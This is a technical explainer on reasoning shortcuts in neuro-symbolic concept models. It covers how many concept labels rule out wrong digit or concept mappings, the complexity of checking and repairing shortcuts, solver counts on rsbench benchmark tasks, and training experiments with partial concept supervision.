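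The disagreement set also shrinks as labels are added, so later labels can be useless even in a task that starts with disagreement everywhere. In the four-output example, suppose we pick outputs at random, with repeats possible. The first label always helps, but after that only half the outputs are useful, and it takes two more draws on average to pick one of them. Random labelling therefore needs three labels on average instead of two. In an appendix, Takemura and colleagues estimate the number of labels random sampling needs as $\frac{|N|}{|\Delta_C|} k \log_2 k$, which gives about 20 here, far too many. They present this formula as an empirical approximation, without a proof.

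Uncertainty sampling is not always the best choice either, because it counts only the number of distinct values, not how many mappings share each one. Suppose ten candidate mappings remain. On one output, eight of them share a value and the other two each have their own. On another output, the candidates divide evenly between two values. The rule selects the first output because it has three values rather than two. If every candidate is equally likely to be the true one, labeling the first output will probably remove only two candidates, whereas labeling the second always removes five. The appendix also describes a greedy rule based on the number of mappings that an answer would eliminate, but gives no worst-case guarantee for it.

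### Why the same number of shortcuts can cost more

The modulo-3 example has three outputs, the values 0, 1 and 2, and two constraints:

$$\varphi(n_1) \equiv \varphi(n_0) + 1, \qquad \varphi(n_2) \equiv \varphi(n_1) + 1 \pmod 3$$

Each output must have the value that follows the previous one, and 0 follows 2. The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Adding 1 to every value, modulo 3, turns each mapping into the next, so this one rotation generates both shortcuts. Every rotation except the identity changes every value, so both shortcuts differ from the intended mapping on every output, and a single pin on any output rules out both.

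In the four-output example, the symmetry that exchanges 1 and 2 turns the intended mapping into a shortcut but leaves 0 and 3 unchanged, so a label on $n_0$ or $n_3$ cannot detect the shortcut. The paper explains this with a constraint graph, which connects two outputs if they appear in the same constraint. Here the graph has two components, one containing $n_0$ and $n_3$ and the other $n_1$ and $n_2$. Each component can exchange its two values while the other stays correct, so each needs its own label.

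The components are not completely independent, because a one-to-one mapping makes a value used by one component unavailable to the others. This is why the first label removes six of the seven shortcuts. It also means that a component whose values are uncertain at the start may not need its own label. For example, two unconstrained outputs form two components, but labeling one leaves only one possible value for the other. A component certainly needs its own label if its values can be rearranged within it without breaking a constraint.

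The problem with separate components is clearer with ten digits. Suppose the training data for an addition task contains only the pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. Their sums are 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. In a one-to-one mapping, only 0 and 1 can sum to 1, and only 8 and 9 can sum to 17. Of the remaining digits, only 2 and 3 sum to 5 and only 6 and 7 sum to 13, which leaves 4 and 5 for 9. A mapping can still either keep or swap the two digits in each pair, so there are $2^5 = 32$ valid mappings.

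The lower bound for 32 mappings and ten values is two labels, but this task needs five, one for each pair of digits. If we chose the digits to label at random, with repeats, we would need about 11.4 labels on average to cover every pair.

Only the first two tasks in the table are from the paper. The last column gives the number of well-chosen pins that is enough to identify the intended mapping.

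| Task, one-to-one mappings only | Valid mappings | Lower bound | Disagreement set | Pins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outputs, modulo 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Four outputs, two sums | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ten digits, five separate pairs | 32 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten digits, no rules | 3,628,800 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The number of shortcuts alone is thus a poor guide to the number of labels needed. The task without rules has more than 100,000 times as many valid mappings as the task with five pairs, but needs fewer than twice as many pins. An estimate also has to account for which outputs the shortcuts change.

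### Ruling out swaps is not enough

A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values throughout the intended mapping and check whether the constraints still hold. Ten digits allow only 45 such swaps. In MNIST-Half, swapping 2 and 3 preserves the sum 2 + 3 = 5 but turns 2 + 4 = 6 into 3 + 4 = 7, so the constraints exclude this swap.

Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if no swap turns one valid mapping into another. They prove that constraints must be discriminative to rule out shortcuts. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, any swap produces a different mapping, which must be invalid. A swap that satisfies all constraints is therefore a shortcut. One example is the double flip on the XOR of two bits, which exchanges 0 and 1.

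The modulo-3 example shows that a task can pass the swap test and still have shortcuts. Exchanging any two values reverses the direction of the cycle and violates a constraint, so no swap is valid. The two rotations are valid, but the test misses them because they move three values at once. Failing the test still proves that a task has a shortcut.

Ruling out all symmetries would not be enough either. In the earlier example with three outputs and the rule "if $n_0$ has the value 0, then $n_1$ has the value 1", only one of the six one-to-one mappings is invalid. Any relabelling that changes at least one value turns some valid mapping into the invalid one, so the task has no symmetry apart from leaving everything unchanged, yet it still has four shortcuts.

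Whether the constraint graph is connected also doesn't determine whether a task has shortcuts. The modulo-3 task has shortcuts even though its graph is connected, while MNIST-Half has none under the one-to-one requirement, even though its graph has two components. Takemura and colleagues suspect that both connectivity and the strength of the constraints matter, but they leave a general sufficient condition as an open problem, so for now one has to check each task separately.

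### Checking for shortcuts is hard in general

Deciding whether the intended mapping is the only valid one is coNP-complete. A shortcut can be checked quickly against the constraints, but no known method gives a similarly short proof for every task that has no shortcuts. All known algorithms for the problem take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof translates a logical formula into a concept task. For each variable in the formula, the task has two outputs and two values, "true" and "false". The two outputs must map to these two values, so every one-to-one mapping represents a choice of true or false for each variable. The constraints always accept the intended mapping, but accept any other mapping only if its choices make the formula true. The proof adds a variable that is true in the intended mapping and must be false in every solution, so that the intended mapping cannot represent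 a solution.

A shortcut then exists if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast test for shortcuts would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability, a standard coNP-complete problem. Each solution corresponds to one shortcut, so counting shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, and is therefore #P-complete.

A pin removes a shortcut if it is on an output where the shortcut differs from the intended mapping. In the four-output example, (0, 2, 1, 3) differs on $n_1$ and $n_2$, and (3, 1, 2, 0) differs on $n_0$ and $n_3$. The other five shortcuts differ on all four outputs, so any pin removes them. The smallest set that removes all seven shortcuts therefore has two pins, one from each pair, and any such choice works.

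Sudoku has the same structure, with clues in place of pins. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) uses groups of cells that must each contain a clue for the puzzle to have a unique solution, and proves that one completed grid needs at least 18 clues. Only some choices of 18 clues determine that grid, so the positions of the labels matter as well as their number.

Takemura and colleagues prove that minimal repair (finding the smallest sufficient set of pins) is NP-hard. Their proof applies to a version where we choose from a fixed list of candidates, each of which may pin several outputs. This version has no rules and no one-to-one requirement, so every output needs a pin, and the difficulty is covering them all with as few candidates as possible. This construction would be trivial if each candidate pinned only one output.

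An older result, from Hatami and Maserrat's *On the Computational Complexity of Defining Sets*, covers single pins. They prove that, given a logical formula and one of its solutions, deciding whether fixing at most $k$ variables makes that solution unique is $\Sigma_2$-complete, which is probably harder still. Here $k$ counts fixed variables, not shortcuts. The problem is to find a choice of variables that rules out every other solution, and even checking one choice is coNP-complete. A formula is a special case of constraints on outputs, where each output is true or false, so the result carries over to minimal repair with single pins when outputs may share values. The construction with two outputs per variable extends it to one-to-one mappings. Neither paper makes this connection.

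*How Many Clues To Give?* (2023) formulates the Sudoku version as a contest between a leader, who chooses the clues, and a follower, who looks for another solution. *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem* (Nagao and Sekiguchi, 2025) proves that finding the fewest clues is $\Sigma_2$-complete for several other puzzles. Whether this is true for every NP-complete problem remains open.

In practice, a sufficient set of pins is much easier to find than a smallest one. The greedy repair algorithm by Takemura and colleagues looks for any shortcut, pins an output where that shortcut differs from the intended mapping, and repeats. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the algorithm ends after at most $k$ pins. It never has to list all the shortcuts, but it requires the intended mapping.

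The algorithm can pin more concepts than necessary. In the task with the rule "if $n_0$ has the value 0, then $n_1$ has the value 1", it might first find (1, 0, 2) and pin $n_1$. It would then find (2, 1, 0) and might pin $n_2$. Removing either pin would bring back a shortcut, but a single pin on $n_0$ would have been enough. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) draws the same distinction between minimal puzzles, which lose their unique solution if we delete any clue, and minimum-clue puzzles, which have the fewest clues possible.

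These hardness results describe the worst case as tasks grow. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* points out that such results do not directly describe the effort needed to solve puzzles of a fixed size, and the same applies to a concept task with ten digits. A solver may handle such a task easily even though no method is fast for all tasks.

### What the selection rule presupposes

Uncertainty sampling needs explicit rules because the learner derives the candidates from them. A model that learns how concepts connect to answers gives the learner no constraints to start from, and Takemura and colleagues exclude such models from their analysis.

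The learner also needs a complete list of candidates. With weak rules, this list can be too long to compute or store, so the researchers suggest using only part of it, such as the first 100 mappings that a solver finds. The bound does not apply to a partial list. When only one mapping on the list is left, mappings outside the list may still be valid. Running the solver once more with the labels added to the constraints is therefore a worthwhile check for alternatives.

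The annotator must be able to answer the labeling query. The theory assumes that one can choose an output directly, but an annotator sees images. To pin the digit 4, someone first has to find an image of a 4, which takes ten attempts on average if all digits are equally common.

Finally, the annotator must answer every query correctly. If the annotator in the four-output example mistakenly labels $n_0$ as 3, the learner deletes the intended mapping and continues with two shortcuts. A correct label on $n_1$ then leaves only the shortcut (3, 1, 2, 0), and the procedure stops with one candidate, just as it would have if both labels had been correct.

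## Solver counts on benchmark tasks

Listing valid mappings by hand works for four outputs but not for 21. Takemura and colleagues therefore used an answer-set solver, a program that takes logical rules and returns every combination of facts that satisfies them. They ran it on eight published tasks to count the shortcuts and determine how many pins it takes to remove them.

### Listing mappings and removing them

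The solver needs neither images nor a neural network. Its input has four parts:

1. A list of the outputs and a list of the concept values.
2. A rule that gives each output exactly one value. An optional second rule gives each value to exactly one output, which makes the mapping one-to-one.
3. A prohibition for each constraint. For $\varphi(n_0) + \varphi(n_3) = 3$, it rejects every mapping in which the two values add up to anything other than 3.
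4. A prohibition that excludes the intended mapping.

Before the search, the program checks whether the intended mapping satisfies all constraints. If it does not, the rules or the data contain an error. Otherwise, every mapping the solver returns is a shortcut. If the solver returns none, the task has no shortcuts, because the search covers all possible mappings.

The greedy repair described earlier repeats this search, adding one pin each time it finds a shortcut. In the four-output example, it adds two pins, and the third search finds no shortcut.

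### Results on eight tasks

The tasks come from rsbench, the collection that accompanies *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It offers tasks with known shortcuts, generators for new data and measures of concept quality. Four of the eight tasks use handwritten digits:

- MNIST-XOR asks for the XOR of two bits.
- MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd are addition tasks with few digit pairs.
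- MNIST-Math asks for the results of several equations at once.

The other four use more complex scenes:

- Kandinsky shows coloured geometric shapes and asks whether the pictures follow a common pattern.
- CLE4EVR shows rendered objects and asks whether two of them match in colour, shape and material.
- BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible driving actions.
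- SDD-OIA replaces those images with synthetic scenes but keeps the same concepts and rules.

The table gives the number of shortcuts with and without the one-to-one requirement. Takemura and colleagues ran both kinds of repair without the requirement, stopped counting at 10,000 mappings and averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, values may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Pins, greedy repair | Pins, random repair |
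|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed | 7.1 (80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed | failed |

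Each search took at most about half a second. On the digit tasks, one or two pins removed all shortcuts. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, repair pinned every output, so choosing the labels carefully did not reduce the number needed. At face value, the number of labels saved by targeting them depends heavily on the rules.

MNIST-EvenOdd shows where a large saving comes from. Its even training pairs are 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12 and 2 + 8 = 10, which link all five even digits. If the extractor maps the digit 4 to the value $v$, it must map 6 to $10 - v$, 8 to $12 - v$, 2 to $v - 2$ and 0 to $v - 4$. These values are all from 0 to 9 only if $v$ is from 4 to 9, which leaves six possible mappings for the even digits.

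The odd pairs (1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12 and 3 + 7 = 10) also leave six options. Together there are 6 × 6 = 36 valid mappings, of which 35 are shortcuts, as the solver found. Pinning any one even digit and any one odd digit removes them all. If the mapping must be one-to-one, the only remaining shortcut swaps the even digits with the odd ones, and a single pin removes it.

The two repair columns do not compare targeted with untargeted labelling. If random repair had chosen among all five outputs in MNIST-Half, it would have wasted its first pin on 0 or 1 in 40% of cases, but it needed only one pin in every run. It therefore probably also chose only among outputs on which a shortcut differs from the intended mapping. Wherever both methods succeeded, they used the same number of pins.

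### Failures that the algorithm should not allow

The failed entries are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Each greedy pin fixes an output that was still wrong in some valid mapping, so the algorithm never pins the same output twice. After at most 8 pins on CLE4EVR, or 21 on SDD-OIA, no output is free and no shortcut can remain. The runs had a limit of 100 rounds, far more than necessary.

Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak rules, under which each pin removes too few mappings. They call the failure consistent with the NP-hardness of minimal repair, but that result concerns only finding the smallest set of pins. Pinning every output always works, and greedy repair pinned every output on BDD-OIA with the same concepts and default rules. They do not explain the failure on CLE4EVR. A program that differs from the published algorithm or an intended mapping that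 violates one of the constraints could produce such failures.

Random repair on BDD-OIA raises the same question. Even if random repair sampled from all 21 outputs with replacement, 100 draws would cover every output in about 85% of runs. The failures are therefore weak evidence that concept labels are ineffective on these tasks.

### How much data the counts include

The solver used the complete arithmetic constraints for the digit tasks. For the other four tasks, Takemura and colleagues wrote a few symbolic examples by hand: two for Kandinsky, four for CLE4EVR and eight for each driving task. Fewer examples mean fewer constraints and more valid mappings, so the counts for these four tasks are upper bounds for the full training sets if the search finished.

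The searches marked "at least 10,000" did not finish. They found many shortcuts for a handful of examples, but the full training data could still leave many or none. The one-to-one search on CLE4EVR did finish. Its eight outputs and eight values allow 40,320 mappings, and the four examples leave 5,760 of them, or one in seven.

To keep the search on Kandinsky manageable, the researchers reduced the task from 18 concepts to 8. The appendix calls the resulting count of 3,455 a lower bound for the full task, while the main text treats all counts as upper bounds. The count is neither, because using only two examples raises it and removing ten concepts lowers it.

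The pins are easier to interpret because additional training examples can only remove mappings. A set of pins that is sufficient for eight examples is therefore also sufficient for the full training set with the same concepts. This makes the 21 pins on BDD-OIA an upper bound, but a trivial one, because there are only 21 outputs. The difference between two pins for ten digits and 21 pins for 21 driving concepts reflects the amount of data in the encoding as well as the rules.

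### The counting tool in rsbench

The suite includes a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts. It translates a task into a logical formula whose solutions are the valid mappings. It then passes the formula to a model counter, which can count the solutions without listing them. The count is exact for simpler tasks and approximate for harder ones. The program covers every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, which does not meet the program's assumptions.

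Takemura and colleagues point out that this approach requires every combination of true concept values. MNIST-Half has 3,125 such combinations by their count, but 18 Kandinsky concepts with three values each have about 387 million. Their method avoids this by using few examples, and it returns actual shortcuts, which are needed to choose a pin during repair. The rsbench developers had proposed using their counter to guide labelling as future work.

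The two programs also count different kinds of mappings. For the XOR of three bits with complete data, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite* gives a count of 24, but the calculation above for three separate networks gave 4. It would explain the difference if countrss also lets the extractor reorder the bits, since three bits have six orders and 6 × 4 = 24. The count would then include the intended mapping, leaving 23 shortcuts.

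The same reading explains the paper's other examples. Six orders and four possible maps for each bit (keep, flip, always 0 or always 1) give 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. With only one training example, half of them fit the XOR label, which matches the reported count of 192. For the logical AND of three bits, a single positive example leaves 48 candidates and a single negative one leaves 336. The positive example rules out more because it requires all three predicted bits to be 1. When the AND data is complete, only the six orders remain.

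### When concepts have different value sets

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, argues that the definition of symmetry in the framework by Takemura and colleagues does not fit the four non-digit tasks. The definition applies one relabelling of concept values to every output, which works for digits because all outputs share the same values. In CLE4EVR's default configuration, however, each of two objects has one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, and "red" has no counterpart among the shapes. The paper is a single preprint from August 2026 and has not been independently replicated.

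One can still apply the definition by numbering each concept's values from 0 and padding the shorter lists to three entries. Xu tested this on the six concepts in the CLE4EVR rule. The rule requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations satisfy it. Besides the identity, only one shared relabelling preserves this set. It swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star, and leaves toroid unchanged.

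This relabelling links the 12 combinations in six pairs. No symmetry connects the other 60 of the 66 possible pairs, so the padded definition counts 90.91% of solution pairs as unexplained. If each concept has its own relabelling instead, 24 relabellings preserve the rule and connect all 12 combinations, which leaves 0% unexplained. The padded result also depends on the arbitrary order in which the configuration file lists the shapes. Changing that order can change which shape the relabelling leaves alone, although the rule treats all shapes alike.

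The objection applies to the four rows of the table that do not cover digit tasks. To fit these tasks into one shared list of values, Takemura and colleagues must have translated the concepts, but they do not publish the translation. Xu explicitly does not claim that their counts are wrong under their own encoding. But without the translation, nobody else can check the counts of 5,759 and 3,455 one-to-one shortcuts, or say exactly what a pin fixes in these tasks. The objection does not affect the four digit rows, because digits share one set of values. It also does not affect the bounds on the number of queries, or greedy repair as a procedure, because neither uses symmetry.

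A different encoding can change the number of labels considerably. Xu's 24 relabellings of CLE4EVR combine two relabellings of colour, six of shape and two of material, and the same combination must apply to both objects. If the extractor relabels each concept one-to-one, labels for one colour, one material and two shapes identify the intended relabelling. Four labels are therefore enough for the six concepts in the rule, though neither paper makes this calculation. Annotators could place all four on two objects with different shapes. Size needs separate labels because the rule ignores it.

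### Driving concepts that the rules leave open

In BDD-OIA, the concept "road clear" is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. Xu confirmed this by checking all $2^{20}$ combinations of the remaining concepts. If those four concepts are correct, a system that derives "road clear" from them needs no pin for it, so it needs at most 20 of the 21 pins in the table.

Xu's analysis also identifies "follow traffic" as a concept that can't be learned from the task labels. The rules allow the car to go forward if the light is green, if it is following traffic or if the road is clear. Whenever nothing requires a stop, the road is clear, so "follow traffic" never changes the action. An extractor that always outputs the opposite value for this concept would still get every action right.

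If the training data contains every combination, this is the only shortcut for a factorised extractor, which can only keep or flip each concept separately. A single pin on "follow traffic" would then be enough, compared with 21 in the table. Excluding contradictory scenes, such as a light that is both red and green, does not change this result. One pin is not enough for other extractors, such as a network that can still label a pedestrian as a red light.

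### Where trained models made their errors

Xu also trained models on the arithmetic tasks in rsbench using only task labels, with ten runs per task. The models gave the correct answer but wrong digits on 94 individual test examples, all with a product of 0 as their task label. No such examples occurred at the 48 other sums and products for which symmetry connects all solutions.

The errors all occur at a product of 0 because multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the other digit is, so the model can read 0 × 7 as 0 × 3 and still give the correct product. Once the model has identified the 0, this example also provides no training signal for correcting the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all the errors moved to the new value. A control with a separate network for each digit produced 101 errors, again all at a product of 0.

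Ordinary misreadings are a simpler explanation that accounts for where the errors occur, but not for how many there are. Xu simulated independent reading errors at each model's own error rates. The simulated errors also occurred at a product of 0, but there were about 6.2 per run, compared with 9.4 in the trained models.

These errors also differ from the shortcuts counted in the table because each is a misreading of a particular image pair, not a consistent exchange of digits. Xu proves that no wrong one-to-one relabelling of the digits preserves all products, so if the training data contains every pair, the nonzero products already determine what each digit means. Labels on pairs with a product of 0 could correct the remaining misreadings, but they aren't needed to rule out a wrong one-to-one relabelling.

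When the labelling budget is limited, the finding suggests starting with examples whose task label narrows down the concepts least. By Xu's count, the driving label "stop, no turns" fits 812,250 of the 1,048,576 possible concept combinations, while "forward, left and right all allowed" fits only 294. If all combinations were equally common, concept labels on stop scenes would therefore add much more information on average. Combinations are less evenly distributed in real traffic, so the actual difference could be smaller or larger.

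Symmetry alone is a poor guide to where labels are needed. In another of Xu's experiments, twenty models trained on CLE4EVR's rule with synthetic inputs made 20,223 concept errors that left the answer correct. Symmetry connects all solutions of that rule, so these errors all had to stay within it. A rule with 0% unexplained pairs can still produce far more concept errors than one with a special value such as 0.

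None of these results measures how concept labels affect training. Takemura and colleagues did not train any networks, and the 94 errors Xu reports come from models trained without concept labels.

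## Training experiments with labels on some concepts

On MNIST-EvenOdd, pinning one even digit and one odd digit removes all 35 shortcuts that the solver found. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on this task with concept labels for one even and one odd digit. The labels alone made almost no difference to the concepts in two of the three model families.

### Sixteen digit pairs and two labelled digits

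The training data contains 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs: the four even and four odd pairs listed earlier, each in both orders. It has 6,720 examples, an average of 420 per pair. All models read each image separately with the same network, and each score is an average over ten runs.

The concept labels cover the digits 4 and 9. Marconato and colleagues say these two labels are sufficient in principle, which matches the solver's result. They count 7 × 7 valid mappings in their appendix, but the equations allow only 6 × 6. Even so, only one mapping remains once 4 and 9 are fixed.

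The appendix does not state how many images had a label. A quarter of the 13,440 training images show a 4 or a 9, so the number could be anything up to 3,360. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how few labelled images are enough.

### Task scores and concept scores

Marconato and colleagues also combined the labels with two loss terms that need no annotation. The entropy term penalises the extractor for using the ten digit values unevenly across the data. The reconstruction term is the decoder penalty described earlier, which increases the loss when the extractor reads different digits as the same one.

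Each cell gives the F1 score on the sums, followed by the concept F1, in per cent.

| Terms added to the task loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
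| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

With labels alone, only Semantic Loss improved, and it still got most digits wrong. Adding the entropy term raised concept F1 from 0.2% to 98.6% for Logic Tensor Networks and from 0.1% to 88.0% for DeepProbLog. The score on the sums barely changed for Logic Tensor Networks, so a team that checked only that score would have had no reason to prefer the model with the higher concept F1.

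These are early results, and later methods, such as the prototype-based extractors in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did much better with few labels.

### Why the two labelled digits were not enough

Any even digit together with any odd digit would be enough, so the choice of digits was not the problem. But the proofs describe a model that satisfies both the rules and the concept labels. In the appendix's confusion matrices, which show the run with the best task F1 for each method, none of the models trained with labels alone satisfied both.

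With labels alone, DeepProbLog misread even the 4s and 9s. The Logic Tensor Network used only three of the ten digit values, yet it got nearly all the sums right. Only two of the 36 valid mappings use just three values:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mapping | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second mapping | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

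The network must have been close to one of these two, which both give 4 and 9 the same value and get every digit wrong. Training had therefore fitted the sums but not the concept labels.

Semantic Loss failed differently, with an extractor that read the 4s and 9s correctly but kept a shortcut for the other digits. Its concept F1 of 21.5% is about what we would expect from getting two of ten digits right. Once the extractor reads 4 as 4, the sum 4 + 6 = 10 leaves only one possible value for the 6, so the remaining concepts contradicted the rules. The model could still give correct sums because a separate neural layer predicts them. That layer can work with any outputs that carry enough information about the digits, even if they are labeled as the wrong digits.

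Training did not satisfy the label term in either DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks, and it did not satisfy the rule penalty in Semantic Loss. These runs do not contradict the proofs, which are about optima, but they show that training can fail to reach an optimum.

Local optima are a plausible reason. Suppose an extractor has learned the first mapping in the table, and the concept labels move 4 from 6 to its correct value. If nothing else changes, the model computes 4 + 6 as 8 and 4 + 8 as 10. A quarter of the training examples contain a 4, and the model gets all of them wrong. The sums become correct again only when the other four even digits have changed. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so the loss on the sums pulls the 4 back towards 6 before the other digits can change.

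Marconato and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but the DeepProbLog scores fit it. The model scored only 85.1% on the sums without any added term, and 98.1% with the entropy term, which contains no information about the sums. Without the term, training had evidently got stuck even though better solutions existed.

### How tuning weakened the labels

The choice of weights may have made matters worse. For each added term, Marconato and colleagues searched over weights from 0.1 to 10, selecting first for the best task F1 on validation data and then for the lowest value of the added term. A shortcut can match the intended mapping on task F1, so the first criterion doesn't distinguish better concepts from worse ones. It also favours weights at which the labels interfere least with predicting the sums, and the labels may have the least effect at those weights.

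For Logic Tensor Networks, concept supervision interfered with the original training objective, and the researchers settled on a weight of 0.01 for the supervision term. At that weight, an extractor that gives the true digit a probability of only one in 10,000 adds about 0.09 to the loss. In practice, a network can therefore keep its shortcut with almost no increase in loss, even though the intended mapping satisfies both terms completely and remains the optimum at any positive weight.

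The appendix lists a label weight of 0.01 for labels alone and for labels with reconstruction, the two rows where labels failed for Logic Tensor Networks. It does not mention this weight for the two rows with entropy, where labels succeeded, so part of the increase from 0.2% to 98.6% could come from a larger weight on the labels. The final weights for the other two methods are in the published code, not in the appendix.

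The paper's explanation is that single remedies tend to interfere with learning the task in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The table supports this for reconstruction, which lowered the Logic Tensor Networks score on the sums by 22 points. Concept labels alone hardly changed the task scores, but a selection procedure that puts task F1 first would tend to hide such interference.

### What entropy and reconstruction contribute

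The entropy penalty and concept labels rule out different shortcuts. On this training data, the penalty is about 0.02 for the intended mapping and more than 0.5 for either of the mappings with three values. It therefore discourages the kind of solution that Logic Tensor Networks had learned.

Entropy alone can't separate the intended mapping from a shortcut that also uses all ten values. The only such shortcut here exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. It has the same entropy as the intended mapping and keeps every sum in the training data correct. But it reads 4 as 9 and 9 as 4, so a concept label on either digit exposes it. With entropy alone, DeepProbLog scored 98.1% on the sums and 0.1% on the concepts. This exchange would produce those scores, although other shortcuts would give similar ones.

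Even with both labels and entropy, DeepProbLog was not fully reliable, and its concept F1 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Some runs recovered all ten digits, but the run in the appendix still failed on the 7. Adding reconstruction raised the average F1 to 96.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.2 points.

In theory, perfect reconstruction should also rule out merged digits. In the experiment, reconstruction was much less effective than entropy, and DeepProbLog with labels and reconstruction still used only three digit values. Perhaps the decoder recovered the digit from the style variables, or rebuilt the images badly.

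The ranking is reversed for Semantic Loss. Labels with reconstruction gave its best concept F1, 61.5%, and adding entropy lowered this to 47.2%. No combination came near the paper's rough threshold of 95%. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the extra neural layer is the cause. A way of adding labels that works for one model family may therefore fail for another, even with the same task and labelled digits.

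The same paper also tested training on a second task, a remedy that needs no concept labels. MNIST-AddMul contains three digit pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. All three model families had a concept F1 of 0.0% when trained on the sums alone, and reached 99.8%, 99.8% and 98.3% when trained on sums and products together. The product 1 × 3 = 3 rules out reading the 1 as 0. The extractor must then read the 0 as 0 to get 0 × 1 = 0, and the sums determine the other digits. If labels for a second task are cheap to collect, they can be a better choice than concept labels, provided the task's rules exclude the remaining shortcuts.

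### Keeping correct concepts through later tasks

All of these models learned from a fixed dataset. In continual learning, a model instead learns a sequence of tasks, and the data from earlier tasks is mostly unavailable later. Neural networks then tend to lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because training on a new task changes weights that the earlier tasks depend on.

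*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), a slightly earlier paper by Marconato and co-authors, studies this problem for tasks that share concepts but have different rules. One of its benchmarks is an addition task with even and odd digits, and MNIST-EvenOdd is a later, harder version of that task. To address shortcuts, the paper combines concept labels with a method that preserves concepts from one task to the next.

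Concept labels can help a model learn the right concepts in one task without protecting those concepts in later tasks. Suppose a model has learned all ten digits correctly and then moves on to new data. Rehearsal, a common defence against forgetting, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data. If those examples are labelled only with their sums, rehearsal protects only the sums. With stored pairs from MNIST-EvenOdd, for instance, the model could drift towards swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, and still get every stored sum right. Concept labels from the first task cannot correct this drift once their examples have left the training data.

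The paper's method, COOL, therefore stores past examples with the concept probabilities that the model gave them, and penalises the model if its later concept predictions move away from those probabilities. Any change in the predicted digits increases the loss, even if the sums stay the same. In the paper's experiments, COOL kept its performance high across task sequences on which other continual-learning strategies failed.

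Concept rehearsal needs no additional annotation because the stored targets are the model's own predictions. It therefore depends on good labels at the start. If the model has already learned a shortcut when it stores its predictions, rehearsal will preserve the shortcut.

### When the model also learns its rules

Everything so far assumes that someone has written down the correct rules, but many concept-based models also learn the step from concepts to answers. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, preprint, February 2025) examines how learning this step affects shortcuts.

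Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is MNIST-SumParity, where a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. In one version, the training data never contains an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, and subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, so every training answer is correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, which they call a joint reasoning shortcut.

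When the model learns its own rules, it can rename concepts without harm. For example, it can label every 3 as 7 and every 7 as 3, as long as its rule reverses the swap. The paper therefore accepts any consistent renaming, and finds the best match between predicted and true concepts before computing concept F1. This makes the scores more lenient than those for MNIST-EvenOdd, where the extractor had to use the right names.

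Even so, learning the rule allows many more shortcuts. For a small range of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 with a fixed parity rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. Both figures match a count for the digits 0 to 3 in which the extractor may also swap the two positions. With the fixed rule, either all digits keep their parity or all change it. In each case, every digit has two possible values, so there are 16 + 16 = 32 mappings, or 64 with both orders.

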